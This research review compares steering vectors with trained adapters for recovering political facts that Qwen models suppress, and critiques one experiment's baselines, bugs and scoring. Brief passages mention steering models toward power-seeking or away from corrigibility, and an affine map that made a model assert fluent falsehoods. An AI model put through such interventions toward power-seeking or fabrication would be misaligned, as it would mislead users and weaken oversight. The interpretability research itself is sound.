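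An experimenter who knows the axis can calculate the size of the sideways part but not whether it will help. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) reports the predicted pattern for 100 concepts in two fairly small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. A stronger sideways push made the concept appear earlier but also made the text break down earlier. Pushing along the axis alone gave the most stable text. Gao concludes that average trends are reliable but results for single prompts are not.

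This account supports entanglement and input dependence as causes of failure, and it suggests computing a separate axis for each prompt as a remedy. That is practical for a concept such as programming syntax, because the experimenter can easily produce an example of the wanted output. For a suppressed fact, she would need an activation that leads to the true answer, but getting that answer is the purpose of steering. She could test the remedy on facts she already knows, but could not use it to discover other suppressed facts.

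### Whether censorship is a special case

Steering results are about as uneven on political censorship as on other behaviours. García-Ferrero and colleagues got very different results in a single model depending on the settings, and honesty steering worked well in one Qwen model and poorly in another. Da Silva and colleagues found similar variation between settings and between models on tasks as simple as translation, so explaining the censorship results does not require a mechanism specific to censorship.

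When a vector fails on a censored topic, better estimation is worth trying first, because more examples, a wider search over doses and layers, or a cleaned vector can make steering work without any nonlinear module. But Braun's hardest behaviours remained hard to steer with all seven kinds of training prompt, although he used only one layer and one dose, and Da Silva and colleagues' search left many tasks unsolved.

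An experimenter could test whether censorship is harder to steer than other behaviours by applying the same steering method to censored facts and politically harmless facts in the same model. The harmless facts would be ones the model usually gets wrong but can state under a different prompt, such as corrections to common misconceptions. If the vectors corrected the harmless facts but not the censored ones, censorship would be a distinct problem. If they failed on both, the difficulty would be in using a fixed vector to bring out particular facts.

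## A direct comparison: steering vectors and small adapters on suppressed facts

The claim that censorship is too entangled for a fixed vector to correct, and may need a nonlinear module, is based on an experiment that Sanchez posted in April 2026. Steering vectors corrected none of five suppressed facts at any of 30 settings, while a small adapter corrected all five.

The experiment supports a much weaker conclusion, because the five facts were not about Chinese politics and Sanchez trained the adapter on the same facts he used to score it. On the political facts he tested separately, a linear adapter did about as well as a nonlinear one.

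### The political facts and their margins

The main data set contains 31 true statements on nine topics, including Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Covid and Taiwan. Each statement has a short context and a set of false completions, which Sanchez modelled on the state-aligned answers in Frank's audits. He sorted the statements into four levels, from neutral to provocative.

One neutral item has the context "Tiananmen Square events". The true completion is that the government deployed military forces against civilian protesters there in 1989. The false ones describe a patriotic celebration, soldiers bringing humanitarian aid, and a negotiated end to the protests. An item passes if its log-probability margin is above zero. Qwen3-8B-Base passed this one with a margin of +17.96, strongly favouring the true completion.

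The model passed 8 of the 9 neutral items but only 6 of the other 22. Sanchez concludes that it expresses or suppresses the same knowledge depending on how hostile the framing is. However, the items at each level of hostility test different facts. The provocative Tiananmen item, with a margin of −17.56, is about mainland China's censorship of the massacre, and its false completions include the claim that Chinese schools discuss the events openly. A model could know about the shootings and still be less certain about what Chinese schools teach.

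The margins also don't fall steadily as the framing gets harsher. For Xi Jinping, they drop from +2.91 to −13.35, then rise to +10.77. For Taiwan, the two middle items fail and the provocative one passes. The choice of sentences probably explains some of this. Margins this large suggest that the score is the sum of the log-probabilities of every token in a completion. If so, a single word in the true version that is 100 times less probable than its counterpart in the false version lowers the margin by 4.6. Scoring the same sentences with an uncensored model would show how much of each margin comes from wording, but Sanchez used only Qwen3 models.

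The 31 items also come from tests on base models, although Sanchez attributes the suppression to the training that follows pretraining. A base model could still have learned some of this suppression. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers used earlier Qwen2.5 models to write trillions of tokens of pretraining text, including textbooks, questions and answers, and instructions. If those models avoided or distorted political topics, Qwen3 may have learned to do the same during pretraining. Without an uncensored model for comparison, a negative margin is weak evidence of censorship.

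### Two adapters of the same size

Sanchez gave his linear and gated adapters the same number of parameters and placed both after the last layer. In the 8B model, the linear adapter compresses the activation's 4,096 entries to 96 numbers and expands those back to 4,096, which takes 2 × 96 × 4,096 = 786,432 parameters. The gated adapter computes two sets of 64 numbers, applies the gate function to one set, multiplies the two sets together and expands the result, which takes 3 × 64 × 4,096 = 786,432 parameters. A fixed vector in the same place would have 4,096 parameters.

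Because no layer follows the adapter, Sanchez could run the frozen model once, store its final activations and train on those. For a political fact with margin m, the loss is

max(0, 1.5 − m)

so training pushes the true completion ahead until it leads by 1.5 and then stops. The provocative Tiananmen item, at −17.56, starts with a loss of 19.06. The neutral one starts at zero because its margin is already large enough.

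Sanchez also included ten general-knowledge facts as anchors, each with a loss of 2 × max(0, 0.1 − m), which penalises the adapter if the model stops preferring the truth. He reports that no anchor fact failed after training, but this is a weak test of side effects because the adapter was trained to preserve those same ten facts.

His own software toolkit gives reason to expect that training an adapter on censored facts will make the model somewhat less accurate on other facts. The toolkit's documentation, *rho-eval v2.6.0*, states that adapters acting on hidden activations consistently lost 5.0 to 8.5 per cent of factual accuracy. Those adapters taught base models to follow instructions, so the loss may be different for censored facts. A general knowledge test before and after training would measure any loss.

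### The 30 failed settings

Sanchez compared the adapter with steering vectors in a separate test on Qwen3-4B-Base, using five facts he calls "security-adjacent", on subjects such as terrorism detection, content moderation and financial fraud. He added vectors at layers 5, 10, 18, 25 and 33 of the model's 36, at doses of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5. No combination made any of the facts pass, whereas the adapter made all five pass and raised their average margin from −8.30 to +199.69.

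Qwen models may not censor these facts. The 14B chat model answered all five security-adjacent questions in English. Sanchez reports no steering test on any of the 31 political facts, so the paper gives no direct evidence on whether a vector can correct an answer about Tiananmen or Xinjiang.

The paper also does not specify which prompts he contrasted to build the vectors, how many he used, at which token he recorded the activations, or whether he scaled the vectors to a standard length. Any of these choices could have caused the failure. All six doses were positive, so if a vector pointed the wrong way, no setting in the search could have worked.

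A dose is hard to interpret without the length of the vector. An earlier version of the toolkit's documentation, *rho-eval v2.2* (2026), gives lengths for a set of steering vectors in Mistral's 7B model. They rise from 0.056 at layer 10 to 6.591 at layer 30, so a dose of 4 would move the activation by about 0.2 at layer 10 and 26 at layer 30. If the vectors in Qwen3-4B-Base varied as much, some of the 30 settings may have barely changed the activations.

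The adapter had no such limit, since training could make its correction as large as needed. Its average margin of 199.69 corresponds to odds of more than 10⁸⁶ to 1 in favour of the true completion. If this test used the same loss as the later ones, the adapter far exceeded its target of 1.5. The experiment therefore compares vectors of unknown size with a module that made a very large change.

Counting only passes also hides partial success. A vector that raised a margin from −8 to −1 would score zero, the same as a vector that did nothing. Reporting the margin at every setting would have shown whether a failed vector was too weak or pushed the wrong way.

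### Steering vectors that worked in the same toolkit

Fixed vectors did improve a similar measure in Sanchez's own tests on ordinary facts. *rho-eval v2.2* describes a search over 48 combinations of layer and dose in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model. The factual score is higher when the model assigns more probability to true statements than to false ones, such as common medical myths. This score rose from 0.474 to 0.626 with a vector applied at layer 24 of 28 at a dose of 4.

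That was the largest dose in the search, so a higher one might have done better. The best layer was 86 per cent of the way through the network. In the 4B test, the nearest layers tried were at 69 and 92 per cent, so the search may have skipped the most useful region.

The sycophancy vector's effect depended even more on the layer. In Qwen2.5, the vector raised the model's score for resisting sycophancy from 0.120 to 0.413 at layer 17. The score never exceeded 0.187 at the other five layers tested, so a search without layer 17 would have made the vector look like a near-complete failure.

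That experiment also produced direct evidence of entanglement. The setting that reduced sycophancy most also lowered the model's score on questions about social bias from 0.773 to 0.543. When Sanchez combined this vector with another meant to protect the bias score, each improvement of 0.1 on sycophancy still lowered the bias score by about 0.137.

The April paper has no comparable measurement, only the vectors' failure.

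### A software bug and a missing check

A programming error could cause the same failure, as Sanchez had discovered with his adapters. In two earlier versions of the work, every experiment on the political facts failed, regardless of adapter type, loss function or learning rate.

The cause was a mistake in how Sanchez's code used MLX, Apple's machine-learning framework. Training uses gradients, which indicate how to change each parameter to reduce the loss. His code passed a plain dictionary of the adapter's parameters, instead of the adapter itself, to the function that computes gradients. The function returned the correct loss but gradients of zero, with no error message, so the adapters learned nothing. In his minimal example, the correct call gives a gradient of length 1.73 and the faulty one gives zero. After the correction, the adapters learned all 15 of their training facts in fewer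 than 50 steps.

This bug probably did not affect the steering vectors. A mean-difference vector, if that is what Sanchez used, requires no gradients, and he checked that the five-fact test used the correct call for the adapter. But the bug shows that a false null result can look convincing. The usual safeguard is a positive control, which the paper does not report. Here, that would mean using the same steering code on the same model to change a behaviour known to respond to steering, such as sentiment.

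### Training on the answers

An adapter with hundreds of thousands of parameters can memorise five sentences, so its perfect score on its own training facts is a poor standard for judging a steering vector, especially if the vector was derived from other material.

Unseen facts make a fairer comparison. The linear adapter for the 4B model passed on 22.5 per cent of the political facts that Sanchez held back from training. If it had the same chance of passing on each of five other unseen facts, independently, it would fix none of them about 28 per cent of the time (0.775⁵), so the vectors' score of zero out of five is not clear evidence that they did worse.

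Sanchez did not test the closest control, which would be a fixed vector trained with the adapter's loss, on the same facts and at the same place in the model.

Casademunt and colleagues made a fairer comparison between steering and training, because neither their honesty vector nor their fine-tuning data contained the answers. They also tried a second vector, built from a single pair of replies, one admitting and one denying an intention to deceive. It performed about as well as the first, which was built from 306 pairs, so the benefit did not depend on one set of prompts.

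### Linear and gated adapters on unseen facts

For the political facts, Sanchez trained each adapter on 15 statements and tested it on the other 16. He did this with five random splits for each type of adapter at each of three model sizes. Every adapter learned all 15 of its training facts. The table pools the five splits, so each cell covers 80 test results.

| Model | Gated adapter: unseen facts passed | Linear adapter: unseen facts passed | p-value for the difference |
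|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 23 (28.7%) | 18 (22.5%) | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 9 (11.2%) | 18 (22.5%) | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 31 (38.8%) | 20 (25.0%) | 0.09 |

The gated adapter did better than the linear adapter in the 4B and 14B models and worse in the 8B model. Across all three, the gated adapter passed 63 of 240 and the linear adapter passed 56. None of the differences is statistically significant at the 0.05 level, and the p-values overstate the precision because the test treats the 80 results as independent, although they come from five adapters and reuse the same 31 facts. In the 14B model, one linear adapter passed none of its unseen facts and another passed six.

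Sanchez suggests that neither type outperformed the other because the routing has both linear and nonlinear parts. Purely linear routing could produce the same result, as could two adapters that had mainly learned to favour certain words. With so few facts, a real advantage for one type could also go unnoticed.

The results weaken his suggestion that an adapter may need to be nonlinear, since a linear adapter can already adjust its correction to the input.

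The "unseen" statements also usually share topics with the training statements, because the experiment randomly splits 31 statements on only nine topics. An adapter could learn from one Tiananmen statement which words to favour in another. Holding back whole topics from training would test whether the adapter had learned something about censorship in general, which an experimenter would need to recover facts she doesn't already know.

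### Two incompatible baselines

The adapters may not have helped with held-out facts at all. Qwen3-8B-Base passed 14 of the 31 political facts (45 per cent) before any intervention, but Sanchez compares the adapters with a baseline of 6.5 per cent for held-out facts and gives that same figure for all three model sizes.

The 8B adapters improved the model if its original pass rate was 6.5 per cent, but did considerable harm if it was 45 per cent. At the higher rate, the unmodified model would pass about seven of 16 randomly chosen facts, while it passed an average of 3.6 with the linear adapter and 1.8 with the gated one. The best of the ten adapters passed seven. The perfect training scores would also be less impressive, because the unmodified model would already pass about seven of every 15 training facts.

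Sanchez appears to have measured the 6.5 per cent once, on all 31 facts, and then used it for all three models, since 2/31 is 6.45 per cent. He describes the figure as an average over the five splits, but five splits of 16 give 80 results, so the nearest possible averages are 6.25 per cent (5/80) and 7.5 per cent (6/80).

The two baselines may come from different ways of computing token scores. In models with tied embeddings, the matrix that supplies a vector for each input token also turns the final activation into scores. Sanchez's formula multiplies the adapted activation by the "embedding weight", which usually means the input matrix. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the 4B model has tied embeddings, but the 8B and 14B models have separate matrices. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) lists the base versions the same way.

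If Sanchez's code followed the formula literally, it used the wrong matrix for the two larger models. A model that normally passes 14 facts might then pass only two. Training would have partly taught the adapters to compensate for that mistake, so their results would be poor evidence about censorship.

This explanation relies on the formula in the paper and does not fully account for the 4B model, where the two matrices are identical. Sanchez may have measured the baseline on a larger model and repeated it in the 4B row. Or his code may have left out the normalisation step before the final matrix, as the formula does. That could have distorted the scores at all three sizes.

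The paper reports an average margin of −4.42 for the nine facts at the second level, but the individual margins it lists for them average −3.40. This mismatch is a smaller sign that the paper combines results from different scoring runs.

Rescoring the adapters with each model's own output matrix would settle the matter. Separate counts of the failing facts an adapter fixes and the passing facts it breaks would also help, since a single pass rate reflects only the net change.

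### From margins to written answers

A model can prefer a true prepared sentence to a false one and still not write the true one when asked. Sanchez acknowledges this and tested an adapter on the 14B chat model as it generated text. Applying the adapter at every token made the output incoherent, but applying it only at the current position, where the model was predicting the next token, produced coherent answers.

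He compared answers to three questions without a formal scoring method. On Tiananmen, the unmodified model described the details as "complex and sensitive" and suggested consulting historical sources. With the adapter, it described widespread protests by citizens with political, social and economic concerns. The second answer is less evasive, but the passage he quotes does not mention soldiers or deaths.

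Sanchez's Xinjiang example is harder to call an improvement. The original answer mentioned human rights, while the adapted one included "counter-terrorism" and "official statements". Sanchez counts these phrases as a more direct acknowledgement of the controversy, but they could just as easily belong to a state-aligned answer.

Sanchez's explanation for the incoherent text also conflicts with the design he describes. To avoid repeating work, a language model caches some of what each attention layer has computed for earlier tokens. He argues that an adapter applied at every token corrupts this cache, so errors build up. But his adapter comes after the last layer, so it can't change what any attention layer computes or caches. Changing the final activations of earlier tokens doesn't affect the next token either, because the model computes the next token's scores only from the final activations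 at the current position.

With the same random token choices, the two ways of applying the adapter should therefore produce the same text. If they did not, something else must have differed between the runs. For example, the adapter may have been earlier in the network than the paper states. Until Sanchez identifies the difference, the result is not good evidence that an adapter must act only at the current position.

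Sanchez also trained a 19-million-parameter adapter to change the token scores directly. It produced repetitive strings of words, and he concluded that hidden activations are the right place to intervene. Yet *rho-eval v2.6.0* reports that a 29-million-parameter adapter, also acting on token scores, taught a model to follow instructions without lowering its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The repetition may have come from how Sanchez trained the smaller adapter for this task rather than from where it acted.

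## Other learned and nonlinear interventions compared with fixed vectors

Unlike his steering vectors, Sanchez's adapters were trained on the answers, had many more parameters and applied a correction that depended on the activation. Other researchers have added these features one or two at a time. Their results suggest that a fixed vector can perform nearly as well as an adapter when both get the same training, and that letting the correction vary linearly with the activation helps a little more. There is much less evidence that the correction has to be nonlinear.

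| Intervention | New activation | What can differ between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained vector | h + v, with v found by gradient descent | Nothing |
| Conditional vector | h + g(h)αv, with g equal to 0 or 1 | Whether the model gets the vector |
| Affine or low-rank map | h + Mh + b | Size and direction, as a linear function of h |
| Nonlinear intervention | h + A(h) | Size and direction, as any function of h |

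### Vectors trained by gradient descent

A mean-difference vector comes from a subtraction, and nothing in the recipe checks what the vector does to the model's answers. Training does check. The experimenter freezes the model's weights, adds a vector v, measures a loss L on the output and repeatedly updates

v ← v − η ∂L/∂v

where η is the step size. Because v enters as a plain sum, its gradient is the total of the gradients at every activation it is added to. Each update therefore follows the average slope of the score over the training prompts.

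Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, trained one vector at the end of every layer in four Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models wrote several solutions to each mathematics problem and received a reward for a correct answer inside a box. The team repeated this training with two alternatives to vectors: updating all the weights, and LoRA, a standard method that adds the product of two narrow matrices, BA, to a frozen weight matrix. LoRA changes a layer's output for an input x by BAx, which is linear in x.

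The table averages the four models' accuracy. GSM8K contains school word problems and MATH contains competition problems.

| Trained on, tested on | No training | Vectors | LoRA (rank 4) | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GSM8K | 24.3% | 77.8% | 80.4% | 82.3% |
| GSM8K, MATH | 15.9% | 45.5% | 45.5% | 42.6% |
| MATH, MATH | 15.9% | 47.4% | 49.4% | 48.7% |
| MATH, GSM8K | 24.3% | 68.8% | 73.0% | 72.1% |

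This is one of the fairest comparisons available, because all three methods were trained on the same problems with the same kind of reward. LoRA beat the vectors in 13 of 16 combinations of model, training set and test set, but only by 2.2 points on average. Sinii and colleagues attribute the difference to LoRA's finer control over what it adds to the residual stream. But LoRA also had more parameters, so the experiment can't separate the effect of input-dependence from that of size. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-4 LoRA has 32,768 parameters, as many as eight vectors.

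The gains over the untrained models are probably smaller than they look. Two of those models scored about 1 per cent, and some of their early failures may have been correct answers marked wrong for lacking the box. The result is still encouraging for recovering suppressed facts, because the vectors seem to have brought out an ability that the models already had. Applying the method to censorship would be harder, because the reward needs a list of correct answers and a vector trained on them could learn to favour their wording.

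Even a trained vector needs a suitable dose. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* that vectors trained at a fixed dose of 1 work poorly, and that the best dose is usually chosen after training by sampling hundreds of steered answers for every vector. They instead train the dose α and the direction v together, using very different step sizes so that neither dominates. For an activation with n entries, the step for α should grow with √n (64 when n is 4,096), and the step for v should shrink as √n grows.

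Bao and colleagues also add the vector only at a few tokens of the prompt. Later tokens pick up the change through attention, and nothing is added while the model writes its answer. On the AxBench benchmark, these vectors did better than ones applied at every token. In this test, the model must work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into an answer while still following the instruction. Both versions are fixed vectors, so the improvement came entirely from where the team applied them.

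A vector computed without gradient descent can sometimes compete with trained weights. In *Painless Activation Steering*, Cui and Chen (2025) built mean-difference vectors from questions a model had got wrong, pairing each question once with the correct answer and once with the model's answer. Across three models, these vectors raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 22 per cent on average, compared with 9 per cent for supervised fine-tuning.

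The same method would suit censorship, since a censored model gives many false answers. But on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, Cui and Chen's vectors helped a distilled DeepSeek model and gave negligible or inconsistent gains in the other two models. The vectors for TruthfulQA and sycophancy also caused substantial losses on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although most of the other vectors did not. A vector that makes a model choose truthful answers to trick questions may therefore make it worse at recalling other facts.

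### Vectors applied only to some prompts

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) adds a second vector, c, that decides whether to steer at all. In simplified form,

h′ = h + g(h)αv

where g(h) is 1 if the activation is similar enough to c and 0 otherwise. The method checks this condition once, on the prompt. If the prompt passes, the model receives the behaviour vector v at every token of its answer.

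A condition of this kind could reduce the side effects of steering against censorship. When García-Ferrero and colleagues steered their 80-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on engineering questions fell by 9 points. With a condition vector for Chinese politics, the model should answer nearly all engineering questions without steering. Finding such a vector should be easy, since Frank's probes could detect a sensitive topic that was absent from their training data.

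Conditional steering still adds the same vector v for every question that passes the condition, so every answer about Tiananmen gets the same push, whether the suppressed answer is "Yes" or "No". If v also overlaps with knowledge of the topic, the condition protects other questions, but steering still damages answers to the ones the experimenter cares about most. The threshold must also be tuned, and *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* describes the method as highly sensitive to such choices.

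*SteeringControl* (2025) tests five popular steering methods on bias, harmful output and hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and measures side effects on behaviours such as sycophancy. Good results depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour. Conditions are therefore worth trying, but success on one model does not reliably predict success on another.

### Affine and low-rank corrections

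An affine map multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant. A full matrix for a 4,096-entry activation would need nearly 17 million parameters, so researchers usually restrict the map to a few directions. *ReFT* (2024) introduced the best-known version, LoReFT:

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The r rows of R are perpendicular directions of length 1. Rh is the activation's position along them, and Wh + b is the target position. The map multiplies the difference by Rᵀ and adds the result to the activation. With r = 1 and an activation of 4,096 entries, the map has 8,193 parameters, about twice as many as a fixed vector.

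The formula contains the simpler methods as special cases. If W equals R, Wh and Rh cancel, leaving h + Rᵀb, which adds a fixed vector. If W and b are both zero, the map removes the component along R. If only W is zero, the map sets every activation's position along R to b. In this last case, with direction (0.6, 0.8) and b = 2, a refused prompt with activation (5, 5) has position 7, so the map subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8) and moves it to (2, 1). An answered prompt already at (2, 1) stays where it is, whereas a fixed vector would have moved both.

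This extra freedom has not reliably improved steering. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared many methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning, and a rank-one version of ReFT was competitive with the other methods that act on activations. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) used the same benchmark's data with a new training objective. It found that LoRA and LoReFT both did worse than a trained vector on larger models, and that LoReFT almost failed completely.

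LoReFT can reproduce any fixed vector, so the form of its equation cannot explain that failure. The cause must be the training or the choice of tokens at which the team applied the map. The paper suggests that a wider search over settings might improve LoRA and LoReFT. Training a fixed vector can go wrong in fewer ways, which helps when examples are scarce.

*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) reports a much larger gain for a linear adapter on a task close to honesty steering. Clark trained the adapter on 800 pairs of prompts that differed in a single word, "honest" or "dishonest". To edit a weight matrix, the adapter splits it into input directions, the strength with which the layer passes on each direction, and output directions. Training rotates the input directions and adjusts the strengths, with opposite rotations for positive and negative doses. Each edited layer remains a linear function of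 its input.

Clark tested the adapter on 1,360 moral dilemmas in which honesty conflicts with another value. On Gemma-3-1B, its steering score was 6.9 times that of simple prompts such as "You are honest". A vector computed by arithmetic failed entirely. But unlike that vector, the adapter was trained by gradient descent and its effect depended on the input. Testing a fixed vector trained with Clark's loss would show how much the training contributed. Results also varied between random seeds, and larger models, including Qwen3-14B, needed more trial and error before the method worked.

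### Nonlinear corrections

*MetaSteer* (2026) makes the usual argument for nonlinear methods, that no single vector can be the right intervention in every context if the model represents a concept differently across contexts. This is correct about the change made at the steered layer, but the argument is weaker for the change in behaviour, because later layers can turn one fixed shift into different effects.

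Nguyen and Le (2026), in *Beyond Linear Activation Steering*, train a small network φ that can run in reverse. It maps the activation into a new space where the classes of behaviour are easier to separate, adds a fixed vector u there, and maps the result back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) + αu)

For example, suppose a model's activations lie along the curve y = x², and φ flattens the curve by mapping (x, y) to (x, y − x²). Adding (1, 0) in the flat space and mapping back takes (−1, 1) to (0, 0), (0, 0) to (1, 1) and (1, 1) to (2, 4). These are moves of (1, −1), (1, 1) and (1, 3), so the same vector in the flat space produces a different move from each point, and each move ends on the curve.

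The move here is (1, 2x + 1), an affine function of the activation, so an affine map could make exactly the same correction without a nonlinear network. Curved activations alone do not show that steering has to be nonlinear. A convincing test would include an affine map trained on the same data.

Nguyen and Le report that their method consistently improves on linear and nonlinear baselines across several model families and behaviours, while largely preserving fluency. It also outperforms methods that transport one set of activations onto another, some of which are affine maps. This is better evidence than a comparison with a fixed vector alone, but the methods differ in their training objectives as well as their functions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

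*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses kernel principal component analysis, which finds the main axes of variation after adding products of the activation's entries as extra coordinates. With a second-degree kernel, one of these coordinates is x₁x₂, the term missing from the linear maps in the earlier truth-table example. The method maps the activation into this larger space, moves it in the direction from one class average to the other, and maps the result approximately back to the original space. It then adds back the part of the original activation that the axes did not capture.

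The team compared this with a mean-difference vector in two small models. The first four rows show the largest rise in the probability of choosing the answer that matched the behaviour, in percentage points. The last four show the rise in a judge's score out of 100.

| Behaviour | Llama-3.2-1B: vector | Llama-3.2-1B: Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini: vector | Phi-3.5-mini: Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
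| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Corrigibility | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |

Curveball did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons, worse in five and the same in one. Its losses on humour and rudeness in the Llama model were large, so the abstract's claim that it "consistently outperforms" linear steering is too strong. Both methods used data sets of 8,000 to 10,000 conversations and the same layer in each model, which makes the comparison fairer than most. However, the team chose the layer by how well it separated the two classes, and good separation does not guarantee good steering. The vector moved all four multiple-choice behaviours in Phi-3.5-mini by less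 than 3 points, yet it worked well on that model's open-ended answers. Testing the vector at other layers might have improved its multiple-choice results.

Raval and colleagues also examined why a single direction might be a poor compromise. They clustered the Llama model's activations for corrigibility and computed a separate vector for each cluster. These vectors pointed well away from the overall vector, which is evidence that the best correction depends on the input. But a few fixed vectors, each applied to its own cluster, might capture the same benefit. The team did not test this simpler method.

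**K-Steering.** Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, start from a classifier. They train a small network with two hidden layers to recognise several tones or debating styles from an activation a. To steer, they move the activation in the direction that most improves the classifier's verdict:

a′ = a − α∇L(a)

where L falls as the scores for the wanted styles rise. With a linear classifier, the gradient would be the same everywhere, and the method would add a fixed vector. Their network uses units that output either zero or a linear function of their input. As long as the same units are active, the gradient stays constant. A single step of K-Steering therefore chooses among many fixed vectors, according to which units the activation switches on.

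The team tested three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. For each method, they used a 12-step search to find the largest dose that kept the text coherent. When steering towards one debating style in Llama-3.2-3B, K-Steering raised the measured probability of that style by 0.56, compared with 0.02 for a mean-difference vector. In OLMo-2-7B, the gains were 0.56 for K-Steering and 0.43 for the vector. Most differences shrank when the team combined two or three tones or styles. The vector did better when they combined two tones in Mistral-7B, where it scored 0.12 and K-Steering scored 0.09.

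The measurement may favour K-Steering because it came from another classifier of the same design, trained on separate examples from the model's last layer. As a check, Oozeer and colleagues took the cases where the two methods differed most and used a language model to judge which answers showed the style more strongly. It chose K-Steering in 10 of 15 cases.

K-Steering lost its advantage over fixed vectors when the team steered every layer at once. On six pairs of debating styles, each method scored higher on two, and they tied on the other two. The vectors' poor results at a single layer therefore do not show that fixed vectors cannot produce these styles.

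K-Steering had fewer side effects in a small check. On 171 MMLU questions, Llama-3.2-3B scored 57.3 per cent with or without it, while vectors lowered the average to between 52.8 and 55.5 per cent. A correction that depends on the activation may affect unrelated questions less. But the classifier was not trained to recognise when to leave an activation unchanged, so the exact match with the unsteered score needs a larger test before anyone relies on it.

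*Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) includes the most direct control for nonlinearity. A nonlinear map changed refusals of harmful requests far more than a linear map trained the same way, but ordinary fixed vectors did about as well as the nonlinear map. The linear map may therefore have failed because of the training procedure rather than its linearity. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) proposes another nonlinear method but acknowledges that the linear representation hypothesis has proved surprisingly robust for many tasks.

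### A small test on political censorship

A self-published model card, hosted by FriendliAI, compares a LoRA adapter for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B with a fixed steering vector on questions about Chinese politics. The developer trained the adapter on 492 pairs of answers, half in English and half in Chinese, and built the vector from the same data. The developer then sampled five answers to each of 29 test items and scored them by checking for expected words.

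The model under test was a merge derived from Qwen3.6-27B. It already passed all 18 items in which the question named the event, so there was little left to correct. The harder items were four neutral questions, such as what happened in Beijing in June 1989. If each answer counts as simply right or wrong, the scores convert to these totals:

| Correct answers | No intervention | LoRA, three passes over the data | Steering vector |
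|---|---|---|---|
| Event named in the question (90 answers) | 90 | 90 | 88 |
| Neutral question (20 answers) | 12 | 18 | 19 |
| "What is the June Fourth incident?" in Chinese (5 of the 20) | 0 | 3 | 4 |

According to the card, training beats steering, but the adapter leads by only one answer overall. The vector did slightly better on the neutral questions and slightly worse on the others. Five samples per item are far too few to rank the methods, especially since the developer found that the same prompt could produce a whitewashed answer, a refusal or a truthful one on different runs.

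The test is still useful because the vector and the adapter had the same training data. Both did much better than the unmodified model on neutral questions, even though the LoRA adapter had rank 32 and could change seven kinds of weight matrix. The test gave no evidence that a fixed vector cannot make a model volunteer the suppressed facts. However, the training and test questions covered the same topics, so either method may have learned which words to produce. Casademunt and colleagues used training data that contained nothing about China. Honesty steering did better than honesty fine-tuning in their larger Qwen model but worse in the smaller one.

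### The costs of a more flexible correction

Flexible methods usually need more examples and more storage. Cui and Chen put a steering vector for a 7-billion-parameter model at under 10 kilobytes and a typical LoRA adapter for a compressed model at about 50 megabytes. Kernel methods compare each new activation with stored training activations. For Llama-3.2-1B, 8,000 stored activations would contain about 16 million numbers, while a steering vector contains 2,048. Raval and colleagues say their method may also slow the generation of every token.

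K-Steering takes several orders of magnitude more computation than adding a vector, because it runs the classifier forwards and backwards at each step. One step still takes much less computation than running the language model. A larger practical problem is that the classifier covers a fixed list of behaviours. *ORBIT* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between expressiveness and flexibility, since an experimenter can add or drop vectors at will but must retrain the classifier to add a behaviour.

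More parameters also make it easier to fit the training answers without learning anything general, as Sanchez's adapters did when they learned every training fact but passed only a minority of the others. For suppressed facts, a flexible correction can also insert an answer that was never in the model. For example, the LessWrong post *Iterative Matrix Steering Forcing LLMs to Rationalize* fitted an affine map from activations for true statements to activations for false ones, using ridge regression, which penalises large entries in the matrix. With a weak penalty, Gemma3-1B contradicted itself about whether the Moon was made of rock or cheese. With a strong penalty, it answered that the Moon was made of cheese and produced a fluent but false scientific explanation.

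This is a single anecdote from a very small model, but it shows why a confident, detailed answer about Tiananmen would not prove that an adapter had recovered suppressed knowledge. An answer can show this only if its facts were absent from the adapter's training data.

A fixed vector is also easier to inspect than an adapter. Sinii and colleagues compared each of their trained vectors with the rows of the model's final matrix to find the tokens it pointed towards. In a Llama chat model trained on GSM8K, the vector at layer 17 was closest to words about correctness and checking, and the one at layer 30 was closest to connectives such as "because" and "therefore". The method ignores what later layers do to the vector, and another language model sorted the tokens into themes, so the labels are only a rough guide. An adapter has no single list of closest tokens, because its correction changes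 with the activation. An experimenter would have to examine it prompt by prompt, and could still miss the prompts on which it does harm.
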